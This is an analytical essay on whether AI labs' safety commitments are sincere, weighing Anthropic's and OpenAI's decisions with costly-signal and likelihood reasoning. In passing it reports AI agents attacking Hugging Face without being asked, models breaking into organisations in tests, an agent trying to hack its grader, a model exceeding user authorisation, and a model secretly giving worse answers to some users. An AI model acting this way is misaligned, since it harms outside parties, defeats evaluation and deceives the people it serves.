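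A third suggestion, from Robert Cialdini and his colleagues, was that empathy makes people sad and they help others in order to feel better. Batson's team told some participants that, whether or not they helped, they would soon watch a video that causes "strong feelings of happiness and pleasure". Those who felt a lot of empathy still tended to help.

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson objected that people are usually sad about something in particular, and that someone sad about Elaine may know a cheerful video won't cure it. She might help Elaine purely to relieve that sadness, and the video experiment could not detect that motive.

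May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, replies by asking exactly what this person wants. She might simply want to feel normal again and believe that helping is the only way. May finds this belief too odd to attribute to her, since everyone knows that moods can improve in many ways. He imagines an experiment in which people who have just heard a joke tend to choose a comedy on television. Nobody would conclude that they want any kind of entertainment but believe that only comedies will do. Alternatively, she might specifically want her sadness about Elaine to be relieved by Elaine's being helped. Then Elaine's benefit is part of what she ultimately wants, and May argues that such a desire is not egoistic.

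The first half of this reply is weaker than the second. A man who fears he left the stove on knows that a funny film won't stop him worrying, so it isn't so odd to believe that a particular distress needs a particular remedy. The egoist's explanation therefore remains possible. But May adds that an explanation must also be about as plausible as its rival, because even a story about an evil demon would fit the results.

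Batson's case has other gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that participants who expected God to punish them for ignoring Janet had a selfish reason to help, even when sealed envelopes hid their choice from other people. Others may have helped because a moral principle or social norm required it, which is neither selfish nor altruistic in Batson's sense. A preregistered study of 680 participants in 2018 confirmed that empathy is associated with helping but did not establish why.

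Batson has made several popular selfish explanations for helping much less believable, though he has not proved that altruism exists. Similar progress would be useful for AI labs. The question is easier for labs in one respect, because a lab can be sincere whether its people were moved by compassion or by principle.

### Whose interests corporate good works serve

A company that pays for a new school may be trying to please its customers, but its managers may also simply like paying for schools, especially with shareholders' money. In *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?*, Cheng, Hong and Shue (2013) tried to tell these explanations apart using the 2003 US tax cut, which lowered the top tax rate on dividends from 35% to 15%. Managers who owned shares could now keep more of any profit the company paid out, so the cut should have made them care more about shareholders' money without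 changing how much the company earned from good works.

If the last dollar a company spends on good works earns a profit, managers have no reason to cut it after such a change. If it mainly gives the managers pleasure, we would expect some of them to cut it. An invented example with three managers shows which ones. Each manager gets as much pleasure from a dollar of corporate good works as from 0.75 cents of their own money.

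| Manager's share of the company | What she keeps of a dollar paid out, before the tax cut | After the tax cut | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.065 cents | 0.085 cents | Spends on good works before and after |
| 1% | 0.65 cents | 0.85 cents | Spends before, stops after |
| 5% | 3.25 cents | 4.25 cents | Never spends |

A manager with a tiny stake in the company would hardly notice the tax cut, and one with a large stake would have no good works to cut. Cheng and colleagues therefore predicted that good works would fall most at companies where managers owned a moderate share. An economic slump or a change in fashion would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

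The study followed 503 large companies, using ratings of how they treated employees, the environment and so on. Average ratings fell after the tax cut. By the end of 2004, ratings for companies in the middle third of managerial ownership had fallen by 0.22 standard deviations more than for those in the top third, and by 0.14 more than for those in the bottom third. The gap with the top third was statistically strong and grew to 0.29 by 2006. The gap with the bottom third was weaker from the start and shrank to 0.10.

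Cheng and colleagues also looked at close shareholder votes on proposals to improve corporate governance, since whether such a proposal gets 49% or 51% is largely a matter of chance. Ratings grew more slowly that year at companies where the proposals narrowly passed than at those where they narrowly failed, by about a third of a standard deviation. In the published version, Cheng, Hong and Shue (2023) add that after the tax cut, companies with moderate managerial ownership rose more in market valuation than others did, as one would expect if they had stopped wasting money.

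The ratings are only a rough measure of spending on good works. The results also apply only to the last dollar spent, so most of that spending could still be profitable. And although the study separates shareholders' interests from managers' wishes, it can't show whether a manager enjoys paying for a school because she cares about children or because she likes to see her name on the building.

Even so, the reasoning counts against a common criticism of AI labs. When a lab becomes less cautious after its investors gain power, critics tend to conclude that its caution was just marketing. But investors would want profitable marketing to continue. If they ended the caution, it was probably costing them money, and someone at the lab had wanted it for a reason other than profit. This argument fails if caution stopped being profitable at about the same time, as Heidy Khlaaf thinks happened at Anthropic.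 To judge her criticism, one would need to know whether customers had stopped rewarding the company's old commitment or investors had stopped tolerating it.

### Charity that follows committee seats

*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), by Marianne Bertrand and her co-authors, found clearer evidence of a strategic motive in donations by the charitable foundations of large American corporations. If a foundation gives because a town is poor, or even because its parent company wants the town's customers to like it, its giving should not depend on which committees the local member of Congress sits on. But if the aim is political influence, the foundation should give more in a district when the district's representative joins a committee that handles the company's business.

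Bertrand and her co-authors found that the foundations gave more in such districts, and that the gifts followed much the same pattern as the companies' openly political donations. The extra money came from companies that the local representative's committee could help or harm. That would be hard to explain if newly powerful representatives were just better at bringing local charities to everyone's attention.

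This study largely vindicates the cynics, and it estimates that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving was politically motivated. That is about two and a half times what companies gave through their political action committees, so it matters a good deal for American politics. But citing the study to show that corporate charity is just lobbying exaggerates the result about sixteenfold. The rest may serve other business purposes, which would need separate tests.

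### ExxonMobil in private and in public

*Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2017), by Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, compares what the company wrote for different readers. It classifies 187 documents from 1977 to 2014 by their position on whether climate change was real and caused by humans. If ExxonMobil's public doubts were sincere, its scientists and managers should have expressed similar doubts to one another.

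About 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers that company scientists co-wrote acknowledged human-caused climate change. Only 12% of the company's advertorials (paid opinion pieces in the *New York Times*) did so, and 81% expressed doubt.

ExxonMobil objected to the method because Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. Many of the advertorials came from Mobil and much of the internal research came from Exxon, so part of the gap could reflect a difference between the two companies. Supran and Oreskes replied in 2020 with a larger collection of advertorials and maintained that the public had been misled.

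An advertisement can mislead people without containing a false sentence. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, explains that readers normally assume a writer has given the reasons for and against in roughly the right proportion, so a page full of uncertainties implies that the science is very uncertain. She thinks technology companies can exploit the same assumption by publicising tests their products do well on and leaving out related tests they do badly on.

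If AI labs are fear-mongering, as some critics claim, the gap between their public and private statements should be the reverse of ExxonMobil's, with executives sounding alarmed in interviews and relaxed in their emails. If the executives turned out to be just as worried in their emails, the fear would be real. The lab might still have publicised it for commercial reasons, because people can profit from announcing what they believe.

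### What a costly signal reveals

When outsiders can't read a lab's emails, they can look at what a safety measure cost the lab. A costly signal is an act that reveals intentions because it would be too expensive for someone without them. In the earlier example of invented labs deciding whether to withhold a dangerous model, the sincere lab would give up as much as $50 million to avoid the danger, and the strategic lab only $5 million. If withholding the model costs $20 million after subtracting all the benefits, only the sincere lab will do it, and anyone who knows these figures can tell which lab is which.

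Withholding the model signals sincere concern only if the net cost is between $5 million and $50 million. Below that range a self-interested lab would withhold it too, and above that range even a sincere lab would not. A critic who dismisses every cheap precaution and demands a ruinous one is therefore asking for evidence that a sincere lab could not give.

Hidden benefits are the main weakness of costly signals. Suppose outsiders see the $20 million loss but don't know that withholding the model will also win a lab a $25 million government contract. Withholding it now earns a net $5 million, so both labs do it, and outsiders who take it as proof of sincerity are mistaken. People who argue over whether Anthropic made a real sacrifice by delaying its first Claude model, which came out in 2023, need to estimate the gains from the delay as well as the losses.

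A promise can also act as a costly signal if breaking it would harm whoever made it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Breaking a public promise would damage the government's reputation. But the promise reassures other countries only if that damage would outweigh what even an aggressive government would expect to gain by breaking it. Otherwise, such a government could behave well until it had the AI and then break the promise.

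Patell and Guest identify two reasons why a country's reassurances may not last. The country may become so powerful that penalties that once seemed large no longer matter to it, and its leaders may change or come to want different things. Either could happen to an AI lab, and its old promises would then be poor evidence of what it will do.

Some signals are hard to fake, however much effort they take to send. A gazelle that sees a predator may leap high into the air, which a slow or sick gazelle can't do. The bright colours that poisonous frogs use to warn predators are easier to fake, since harmless frogs can have them too. Rosenstock places AI developers' signals on the same scale. An ethics statement is easy to fake, and even employees who wrote it sincerely may be unable to make the company follow it. She says such statements can't separate honest companies from dishonest ones, writing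 that intentions "are not the sorts of things that can be detected". She recommends looking for signals that a company could hardly send unless they were true. Letting outside auditors choose their own tests and publish the results without the lab's approval comes closer to such a signal than publishing the lab's principles does.

Even a good signal can become less informative once people are rewarded for sending it. Rosenstock cites the story of British officials in India who offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. If banks began to prefer AI suppliers that publish long safety reports, every lab would soon publish them, and a report's length would be very weak evidence of which labs were worried.

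### Tests for an AI lab

Researchers can't randomly assign incentives to AI labs, but outsiders can watch for changes in a private benefit that have nothing to do with the danger. For example, if a law required every lab to publish its safety tests, publishing them would no longer earn any one lab much credit. A lab that had been running extra tests for the good publicity should then drop any that the law doesn't require. The main difficulty is that there are only a handful of leading labs, whereas Cheng and colleagues had 503 companies, and several things usually change for the labs at once. Outsiders could get somewhat more data by comparing a single lab's releases, for example to see whether it spends less time on testing when a rival has just launched a better model.

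Outsiders can look for cases where safety and profit require different things. Protecting a model from thieves is weak evidence of sincere concern, because a theft would also cost the lab revenue. Careful checks on a model that the lab uses only internally are better evidence, since no customer will buy the model and few people will hear about the checks. Outsiders can apply this test now, although they often depend on the lab's own account of what it did.

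Comparing private and public statements requires internal documents, which usually come from lawsuits, leaks or former employees. Each source has its own bias. Leakers choose what to leak, for example, and executives who expect a lawsuit write careful emails. A lab that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus, and investors can sue over misleading statements in it, so the lab has a reason to be frank about how dangerous it thinks its models are and how much its business depends on a reputation for safety. Anyone could then compare the prospectus with the chief executive's speeches.

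A lab's conduct when nobody is watching would be the most informative, but it is the hardest to study because outsiders learn of it late or never. A lab that expects leaks also never feels entirely unwatched, like the participant who believed that God could see into the envelope. The best evidence would come from decisions that nobody at the lab thought would interest anyone. For example, an auditor with access to the records could check how thoroughly the lab had tested a minor update that no journalist wrote about.

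## What the labs' record shows about their motives

Outsiders know of only a few decisions in which an AI lab had to choose between safety and something else it wanted. Nobody can measure likelihood ratios for these decisions, so any figure is a rough judgment that a reader could reasonably halve or double. Most of these decisions are Anthropic's, because it makes the strongest claims about its own motives and attracts most of the accusations.

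### The delayed release of Claude

Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It held Claude back until March 2023, explaining that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, read the delay as a costly signal of restraint.

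CSET writes mostly about governments and distinguishes four kinds of costly signal by when the sender bears the burden. The table applies them to AI labs, with examples that aren't CSET's.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example from an AI lab | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public commitment | Promising to pause if safeguards are inadequate | The lab can rewrite the promise |
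| Sunk costs | At the start | Moving engineers from improving models to securing them | The work may also protect revenue |
| Installment costs | Over the following years | Giving outside evaluators lasting access | The lab can end the access |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though it may earn the money back | Research into how models work internally | The research may improve the product |

How much Anthropic sacrificed by delaying Claude depends on what it expected in 2022. Hardly anyone foresaw that ChatGPT would have about 100 million users within two months, and the founders deserve no credit for giving up a chance at such a large market when they didn't know they were doing so. Anthropic was also a small research company with few people to run a consumer service, so a strategic lab in its position might have waited too. A lab worried about safety was perhaps twice as likely to delay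 as an indifferent one.

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board. A few weeks before the board fired Sam Altman, he complained to her that the report favoured a competitor. Her praise for Anthropic went against her own company's interest, which makes her a better witness than a rival's chief executive. But she was not wholly detached, because she had once worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research whose co-founder is married to Daniela Amodei.

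Anthropic has since become what *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) calls "one of the most aggressive frontier scalers". It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). The same founders are in charge, but the delay in 2022 lost them some attention as a start-up, and a delay now could cost billions. Their earlier choice is therefore poor evidence of what they would do today.

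Dubach thinks that Dario Amodei gave up even more in November 2023, and that this says something about his motives. After firing Altman, OpenAI's board offered Amodei the top job or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. This is weaker evidence than Dubach suggests. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave within days, so someone who wanted money or power might well have preferred to keep his own company. Wanting careful people in charge of the leading lab might even have been a reason to accept.

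### A pledge dropped and a contract refused

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. There is no public record of this promise delaying a model. In May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that its new Claude Opus 4 needed a higher level of protection, it turned on the stronger safeguards and released the model the same day. The promise may have forced the company to get the safeguards ready on time, or the company might have released the model on the same date without it.

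Anthropic weakened the policy in stages. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that in October 2024 the company replaced some numerical limits with looser descriptions. Within a week SaferAI, which grades labs' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and a year later it cut the score to 1.7. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with regular reports on risk, outside review in certain cases and a roadmap of nonbinding goals. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

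*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month, at a valuation of $380 billion. But the company announced the funding on 12 February, while the old promise was still in force, so the investors were evidently willing to fund a lab bound by it, unless someone had told them it was about to be dropped.

A strategic lab would drop a promise to pause once keeping it looked likely to become expensive, and Anthropic dropped its promise while its models were improving fast. A sincere lab might do the same if it had concluded that pausing alone would only let a less careful lab take the lead. That belief is convenient, but it is consistent with the exception for a lab that is far ahead. The replacement fits sincerity less well, because a lab that still meant to pause when it had a comfortable lead could have written a firm rule for that case, and Anthropic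 mostly wrote goals. The revision is perhaps two or three times as likely from a lab with limited concern for safety as from one that would accept very large losses for it.

In the same week, Anthropic refused the US Department of War's demand that it lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The department had threatened to cancel a contract worth up to $200 million and to label the company a "supply-chain risk", which could drive away other customers who do business with the military. The later events in the table come mostly from Dubach and from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

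| | Foreseeable when Anthropic refused | Came later |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | Losing the contract, the "supply-chain risk" label, a hostile administration | President Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Claude, and an appeals court ruling in September that upheld the label |
| Benefits | Approval from employees and some favourable press | Claude at the top of Apple's American app chart within days, and court rulings in Anthropic's favour in March and August |

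Critics who say Anthropic's refusal was good advertising are usually thinking of the benefits that came later. Anthropic could reasonably have expected some sympathy, but there are safer ways to win customers than a fight with the government. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department within hours, saying that it had kept similar limits, so an AI company could evidently find commercial reasons to sign.

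A lab with some principle at stake is perhaps three times as likely to refuse as one that cares only about money. Anthropic's refusal is weaker evidence that it fears a catastrophe from AI, because a company could object to surveillance and automated killing without believing that AI might escape human control. The refusal is also no evidence against Ben Thompson's view that Anthropic wants the final say over how people use AI.

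A lab with a limited concern for its principles could have made both of that week's decisions, even though they look contradictory. Suppose that refusing the department's terms meant losing the $200 million contract and a 50% chance of losing another 5% of sales. Anthropic's sales were roughly $10 billion a year by Dubach's figures, so the expected cost of refusing was $200 million plus $250 million, or $450 million. A long pause during rapid growth could have cost many times more. A lab willing to give up about $1 billion for its principles would therefore refuse the terms and drop the promise to pause. A lab that cared only about money would probably have accepted the terms and dropped the promise. One willing to give up almost anything would have kept the promise unless it thought the promise useless.

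### Three questions asked in advance

In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable, a forum post complained that critics were treating every new safety measure as a fraud. Its author admitted to having no idea whether Anthropic was sincere, and proposed three questions to ask over the following weeks:

1. Will Anthropic call more loudly for a pause or for global regulation? A yes would be a sign of sincerity, and a no a sign of self-interest.
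2. Will Fable help people do research on AI safety? A yes would suggest that Anthropic was only trying to stop AI systems from building their own successors.
3. Will Anthropic explain why Fable secretly gives worse answers to people developing frontier models, when it could openly refuse? If it can't, the policy was probably a badly considered attempt to slow its adversaries.

Anthropic soon replaced secret degradation with a visible hand-off, which removed the most objectionable part of the policy. But either a lab worried about the risks or one afraid of losing its customers' trust would have made this change. The question about safety research was also unlikely to settle much. The post's author conceded that an answer of no would be hard to interpret, since research that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too.

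The question about advocacy got a clear answer on 12 September, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

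Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold what it produced, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

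Anthropic met the forum post's standard, but the standard was too easy, because a strategic lab in the same position would probably have met it too. Anthropic was ahead of most of its rivals, and a general slowdown would help it stay there. It was also preparing its share offering, so any commercial reason to look responsible already existed when the post's author chose the question. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If a worried market leader had a 90% chance of making such an appeal and an indifferent one a 70% chance, the likelihood ratio in favor of worry would be only about 1.3.

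The part about evaluators is better evidence. Outsiders with lasting access to a lab can find things it would rather keep private, and Anthropic accepted them before any rival had agreed to. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with them by November. How much this shows about Anthropic's motives depends on whether the evaluators can publish a damaging finding and still keep their access.

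Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, found that people read the September essay as anything from a marketing ploy to a timid half-measure. He thinks Amodei is "mostly honest", partly because Amodei was asking for regulation long before he had the power to shape it. That is a good reason to think the share offering didn't create his views, but it helps less in explaining their timing. The Fudan analysts had noted that Amodei did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He wrote in the essay that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, so a pause then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic's position in the market changed over the same three years, so we would expect him to change his mind under either motive.

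### The first delay

A better question in June would have been whether Anthropic would slow down before its rivals, and by how much. Customers saw no delays in the two months after the essay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. Karpf (2026) had noted in September, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the share offering.

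On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, which had planned to begin pretraining its next model that month, would now wait until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if the company's safeguards were not good enough by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

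Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company began a trial of a rule that it wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading lab. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

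These measures are evidence against the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua's prediction in September that no company would actually slow down. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the delay was real and what was given up for it.

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened, since nobody outside had seen the original date. Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. One of the new outside evaluators could settle the matter by checking whether the November date appeared in plans that Anthropic made before September.

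The prospectus also shows that Amodei didn't invent the delay for his essay. But in the passage that Tech Trenches describes, the delay was meant to protect the model from theft. Better alignment appears as a purpose only in Amodei's public account a month later. Of the two purposes, preventing theft is the one that a company with no fear of AI would also pay for.

The delay probably cost Anthropic little money. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, which is about $1.3 billion a week. If a six-week delay to its next model costs Anthropic 5% of its sales for six weeks, it loses about $390 million, a small amount for a company with $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although Tech Trenches notes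 that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

The delay looks larger when measured in time. Amodei called it "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Some of the loss is recoverable, since Anthropic continued its smaller research projects and could use the idle computing power to serve customers. Google showed no sign of waiting. It had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

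A lab interested only in publicity could have announced a new ethics board and trained its model on schedule. The delay is perhaps two or three times as likely from a lab that fears its own models as from one that doesn't. It is weak evidence of how much more the company would give up, since a lab that accepts delays of weeks but not months would have done the same.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Whether the company keeps that promise could eventually reveal more about its motives. The pressure will be considerable, because Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, $69.8 billion of it due within a year. But the seven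 founders together control 50.1% of the votes, so if Anthropic starts training in January with safeguards that its own evaluators call inadequate, they won't be able to say that other shareholders outvoted them.

### Pauses that labs disclosed afterwards

A lab that restrains itself for publicity has no reason to do so in secret, but three times in August 2026 a lab disclosed its restraint only after it had begun. On 7 August OpenAI said it had paused internal work on its model Astra that did not meet stricter controls, and on 18 August it said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks.

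This makes publicity an unlikely motive, but it leaves others. The attack on Hugging Face was public by then, and Anthropic had admitted in July that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. A company whose software has just attacked outsiders has legal reasons to stop what it was doing, whether or not it worries about humanity. It also has technical reasons, because a model that cheats on its tests is a poor product, and Amodei's account of the attack includes an attempt to hack the system that graded the agents' performance.

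Outsiders also know only about the quiet pauses that labs later chose to reveal. They don't know how often researchers asked for a pause and executives refused. Worried labs are therefore perhaps one and a half times as likely as indifferent ones to have made the August pauses. The pauses would be stronger evidence of worry if they had come before anything went wrong.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the fear of lawsuits

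On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users authorised it to do.

Fear of liability explains the decision to shelve the model well. If a customer's AI agent breaks into another firm's computers, the victim can probably trace the attack and sue. A coalition of advocacy groups has already accused Anthropic and other developers in court of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, as Moran reports. A lab would have shelved the model whether it feared only lawsuits or feared for the public, so the decision is only weak evidence of its motive.

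Fear of liability explains less of a lab's caution as the possible harm grows, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the lab can lose only its $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $10 billion. If releasing the model would earn $15 billion, a lab that fears only lawsuits will release it. Anthropic makes a related point in its prospectus when it warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. A lab that withheld a model because of a small chance of an enormous disaster would therefore give much better evidence of concern for others than OpenAI did by withholding a model that disobeyed instructions in its tests.

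The law also gives labs a reason to keep quiet about danger. The advocacy groups' accusation includes the word "knowingly," and knowledge is much easier to prove against an executive who has spent years warning that his product could be catastrophic. A lab concerned only with avoiding lawsuits would fix dangerous models and say little about them. Fear of lawsuits therefore explains some of the labs' caution but makes their public warnings harder to explain.

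OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is a more useful comparison because it can't easily be an advertisement. OpenAI depends less than Anthropic on a reputation for caution, and the news about the model came from a newspaper. If ordinary prudence can lead a lab to hold back a dangerous model, critics don't need marketing to explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos, and Anthropic's defenders can't treat the restriction as a sign of unusual virtue.

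### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, whereas SpaceX used 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If Anthropic's executives exaggerate the danger in public, one would expect them to play it down in a prospectus, where exaggeration could hurt them.

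This is weaker evidence of sincere fear than it seems. Investors can sue a company for hiding a risk but have little reason to sue it for listing too many. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Nolan notes that Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. After that, even an executive who thought the number absurd would have wanted the risk in the filing.

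The tone of the prospectus may be more informative than the length of the list. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, so as to sound as much like a normal business as possible. If he is right, Anthropic expected alarm to put investors off. That would undermine the charge that its warnings were meant to raise the share price, though the warnings could still help it with customers, recruits or legislators.

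Anthropic does not look candid when its prospectus is compared with Amodei's September essay. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, combined with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. In the essay, Amodei wrote that companies should pursue this kind of self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". The statements are compatible, since Amodei objects most strongly to AI that builds its successors without any human involvement, and Anthropic keeps people involved. But someone who read only the essay would expect a more reluctant company than someone who read only the prospectus.

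Anthropic's statements also differ on whether safety pays. Daniela Amodei said in December 2025 that the market would reward it. Anthropic later told investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, in a passage quoted by Tech Trenches. The passage is evidence that the company expected at least some of its caution to lose money, though it isn't an admission, since a prospectus has to describe what might go wrong. A purely strategic account of Anthropic's motives would have to explain that expectation.

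### Private messages and a resignation

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later sued it for abandoning its charitable mission, and the lawsuit made many old emails and notes public. They show that two other founders, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever, expressed concern about AI in private as well as in public, before either had an AI product to sell. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was probably impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. In January 2016 Sutskever explained to Musk that publishing everything could one day help an unscrupulous group build an unsafe AI.

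The founders also discussed private benefits in the same correspondence. Sutskever added that sharing research was still the right policy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". In notes from 2017, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" OpenAI says that Musk's lawyers took such lines out of context. Either way, a person can worry about both the future of humanity and his own fortune, and the messages as a whole fit the mixed account better than either of the others. Such messages are perhaps four or five times as likely to exist if the founders' fear was real as if they had made it up. But they are weaker evidence of the labs' motives today, because they are a decade old, most concern OpenAI, and the people who wrote them have since become very rich.

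There is some comparable evidence about Amodei. He was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic. According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), he argued inside OpenAI in 2019 that the company should make its language models larger as fast as possible but not release them immediately. So he already believed that careful people should get to the frontier first, before he had a company whose existence depended on it. The belief was convenient even then, since he led the research he wanted to expand, and OpenAI soon promoted him. He seems to have held it sincerely for a long time, though that doesn't make it correct.

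In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. He gave up unvested shares that could have been worth a great deal on the stock market two months later. Some people suspected an orchestrated campaign, because his warning prepared the public for Amodei's essay a few days later. To support this, they would need to show that Coxon received something worth more than the shares. Without such evidence, his resignation strongly suggests that he was afraid, because someone who was afraid would be perhaps ten times as likely to resign this way as someone who wasn't.

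Coxon's resignation, however, is evidence about him and only indirectly about Anthropic. It is hard to maintain that fear of AI there is only a performance for outsiders when at least one person gave up a fortune over it. But someone who resigns because he fears what his company is building is unlikely to approve of the company's decision to build it. Resignations like his could leave Anthropic with people who are entirely sincere and nearly all hold the belief that suits the company, much as only the labs that believed in staying at the frontier survived in the earlier example of a hundred labs.

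## Whether motive matters when the conduct is good

If Anthropic really delayed training its next model by six weeks, the world got the same delay whether the founders were frightened or wanted good press. That is a reason for outsiders to look only at what the labs do and stop asking about motives, though it may not be a sufficient one.

### Judging a measure by its effects

A safety measure is good if it prevents more harm than it causes, whatever the reasons for proposing it. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer, came out in favor of international limits on them. It was well placed to sell the substitutes, but the limits were still good policy. Many of the campaigners who brought Prohibition to the United States were sincere, but the ban enriched gangsters.

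This standard can count against a lab as easily as for it. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* sets aside Dario Amodei's "specific motivations" and attacks what his proposals would do to competitors. It compares the proposals to an approval process for generic drugs that established drug companies have made too expensive for any generic to pass. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the government be able to block models it considers too risky, and The New Republic pointed out that Anthropic was then nearing a valuation of $1 trillion. Whether the government should have this power depends on whether testing would catch dangerous models and what it would cost a small developer whose models are harmless, not on Anthropic's valuation.

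The standard works best when outsiders can examine the whole measure. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz judged that a leaked draft bill, which Anthropic had shared with Congress, was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He didn't need a theory of Anthropic's motives to reach that view. But in April most people had to take Anthropic's word for how dangerous Mythos was, and when people can't check a claim, the interests of whoever makes it matter. Lawfare advises policymakers to hear Amodei out with "healthy skepticism", since his financial stake may affect his analysis.

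Knowing supporters' motives can also help a legislator decide which clauses of a law to examine closely. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists to reduce drinking and the bootleggers to reduce competition. But only the Baptists would have welcomed a clause that paid for more police to chase bootleggers.

### Motive as a forecast

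A better reason to care about motive is that it helps predict what a lab will do next. Suppose two labs both let outside experts test every new model for a month before release. Banks like this, so each lab gains $10 million a year after the cost of the delay. For three years nobody can tell the labs apart. Then banks start to take such tests for granted, and the testing now costs each lab $5 million a year.

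| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Most it would give up each year for safety | $20 million | Nothing |
| While the tests earn $10 million a year | Keeps testing | Keeps testing |
| When they cost $5 million a year | Keeps testing | Stops |
| If they ever cost $25 million a year | Stops | Stops |

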